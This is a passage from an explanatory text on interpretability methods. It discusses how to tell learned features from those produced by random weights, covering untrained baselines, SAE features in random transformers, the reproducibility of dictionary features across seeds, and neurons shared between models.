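Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs reduced both the number of face-selective units in the comparison, from 4,267 in untrained networks to 3,561, and their average selectivity. Adding a set of face images to the training data raised selectivity above the untrained level, but the 3,585 face-selective units were still fewer than in the untrained networks. Someone who examined only the networks trained on ordinary photographs could easily credit training with creating the face units.

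### Measuring the gain

Random filters respond to orientation and much else, so a fairer measure of learning is how far a trained network scores above an untrained one. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with triangles. A later version of Inception was shown a complete triangle, its three corners with the sides missing, and the same corners turned so that they no longer lined up. People tend to see a triangle in the second picture but not in the third. Kim and colleagues measured how much more the network's activations for the complete triangle resembled those for the aligned corners than those for the turned ones.

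The untrained network showed the effect, though more weakly than the trained one. Networks trained on white noise, or on photographs with their pixels rearranged, did not show it. Training can therefore remove a preference that was present with random weights, so a trained network's gain over the untrained network's score is a net change. A trained network that scores the same as the untrained one may have kept its original preference, or lost it and learned it again.

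Kim and colleagues measured a whole layer, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to any one neuron. If, for example, 300 of 1,000 neurons count as orientation-selective before training and 360 do afterwards, the gain is 60 neurons, but we can't tell from the totals which neurons owe their selectivity to training. The gain can also be positive in some layers and negative in others, as it was in the OpenCLIP model that Mohan and colleagues tracked.

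A single unit's score is stronger evidence of learning if it exceeds the scores of all untrained units. A correlation just above 0.5 with the boundary model of Pospisil and colleagues is weak evidence, but the best fits in their trained AlexNet are stronger, since no untrained unit matched them. The search has to be equally thorough in both networks, because the best of 10,000 random units will score far higher than a typical one.

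Kalfas and colleagues found that the deepest layers of trained networks were especially sensitive to the difference between straight and curved outlines in irregular shapes, while untrained networks showed no such bias. Such a result shows that architecture alone doesn't explain the preference. But even when random weights can produce a preference, training may still have produced it in a particular network.

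### Readable features from random transformers

Dictionary features need the same check, because an SAE can find structure in the activations of an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model explained what activated the feature, then used that explanation to judge whether marked words in other passages activated it.

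In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The explanations did little better than chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed the consistent link between words and activations.

One possible cause is that text already has a structure that SAEs can recover. Suppose an input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active properties and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

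$$Wx=(WD)z$$

so the same few properties are active, only along new directions. Heap and colleagues found similar behaviour in small random networks with nonlinearities, although they leave open whether this explains their main result. Photographs contain sparse edges in much the same way, so an SAE trained on a random image network might well contain convincing edge features.

Heap and colleagues cite contrary work in which explanation scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure after training. In their own experiments, random copies of the smallest models also scored lower than the trained versions. Features from random models typically responded to only one or a few distinct words, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues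 conclude that the scores are insufficient, but explicitly do not conclude that SAEs find nothing learned. For shapes, translation invariance could serve as a similar test to variety of words, since it separated trained from untrained AlexNet much better than a good fit to centred shapes did.

The dictionary can also be random while the network is trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs on language models with SAEs that had some parts frozen at random values. The frozen versions scored 0.87 for explanations, against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. One version let each decoder direction move up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves about a third of its squared length free to fit the data, so its success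 is weaker evidence than it would be with fully random directions. Even so, good scores on these measures can't establish that an SAE found the network's own concepts.

### A second dictionary for the same network

If a dictionary feature belongs to the network, another SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features one to one across each pair, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, to maximise the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared for a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary. Across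 nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared features had accurate explanations, so an interpretable arc feature in one dictionary could easily be missing from another. Overlap was greater with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and SAEs that used the ordinary ReLU and $\lambda$ penalty.

A cosine threshold is awkward for continuous properties such as orientation. Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle of arc orientations with eight evenly spaced features, and one set is rotated by 22.5 degrees relative to the other. Every feature has a partner with a cosine of 0.92 and counts as shared, although the two respond most strongly to noticeably different arcs. With three evenly spaced features per SAE and a rotation of 60 degrees, the best cosine is 0.5 and no feature counts as shared, although both SAEs cover the same circle.

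Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that much of the instability is of this second kind. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs on average, though most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another, which suggests that they lie in a similar region each time. By one measure, though, the unstable directions spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions.

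Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way and fire on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly in two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its partner from another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

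$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

The sums run over images. An ablation transfers if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which allows, for example, a change in exactly the right direction but half the size. Each setting had five SAEs and 2,560 pairs. The last column includes only close matches, whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that carry across | Share of close matches that do |
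|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 89% |

No ablation had the same effect with the second SAE when its decoder directions were random. This is a weak control, because even the closest of thousands of random directions in a 768-dimensional space will rarely have a cosine above 0.2 with the original. The close matches are more informative. At layer 6, about two in five pairs with cosines high enough to count as shared had clearly different effects when ablated.

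Li's results also make it less reassuring that features from two SAEs share a region of directions. If an unstable feature were only a different combination of the same components, a weighted sum of the second SAE's features should reproduce its effect. Li fitted such sums using all the second SAE's features, but for features without a close match, at most 11 pairs passed in any setting. The shared region doesn't determine when a feature fires, and a sum with fixed weights can't recover that information.

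The dictionaries may partly explain the low figure for layer 6. Li trained them on 4,000 images, and at that layer about 552 of the 6,144 features were active on each patch, which is not very sparse. A feature that reappears in a second dictionary is unlikely to be a quirk of the first, but its label can still be wrong. If a small SAE's arc feature is skewed toward circles, a second SAE would probably repeat the error because it learns from the same data.

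### Units that return in other networks

Neurons don't depend on a dictionary, so the question is whether similar neurons appear when someone trains another network. "Curve Detectors," a study of InceptionV1, reports that every vision model the team had explored in detail contained neurons that detect curves. This claim is about a type of unit, so it doesn't require each model to have a counterpart of neuron 3b:379 with the same preferred orientation and the same weak response to edges. Recurrence also doesn't show that training produced the units, since face-selective units recurred across untrained AlexNets with different random weights.

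In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons with counterparts in another model, and did the same for untrained networks. They gave two models the same inputs, correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other, and counted a pair as shared if each neuron was the other's best match. For vision, they compared recognition models such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP with image generators, using 50,000 generated pictures. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with network size, so neither the architecture nor the matching method explains the pattern in trained models.

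In trained networks, the number of shared neurons grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60 per cent. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which concepts compete for a limited number of neurons. In this model, the most useful concepts have neurons almost entirely dedicated to them, while the rest remain mixed in ways that differ between networks.

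They also found that shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the others did not. For language models, they measured selectivity by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vector for every word in the vocabulary and calculating the excess kurtosis, which is high when the weights align closely with only a few words. For OpenCLIP, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether they reflected a single coherent visual feature. The proportion of neurons judged coherent rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the rest.

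Part of the gap between the two groups arises because selective neurons are easier to match. If a shared concept accounts for 80 per cent of a neuron's variance in each of two models and the remainder is unrelated, the neurons' correlation is 0.8. If it accounts for 40 per cent, the correlation is 0.4, and either neuron is more likely to correlate better with a different one. The change with scale is more interesting, though Dravid and colleagues caution that their measures are proxies suited to comparing groups of neurons.

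In a test with known labels, a shared neuron in a language model picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages with an F1 of 0.98, while an unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. The vision results have no comparable test. A judge that saw only the top images for neuron 3b:379 could find them coherent because so many show clocks. Measuring how both neurons in a matched pair respond to the same drawings of arcs, angles and lines would test whether they share a preference for curves or only for the objects that contain them.
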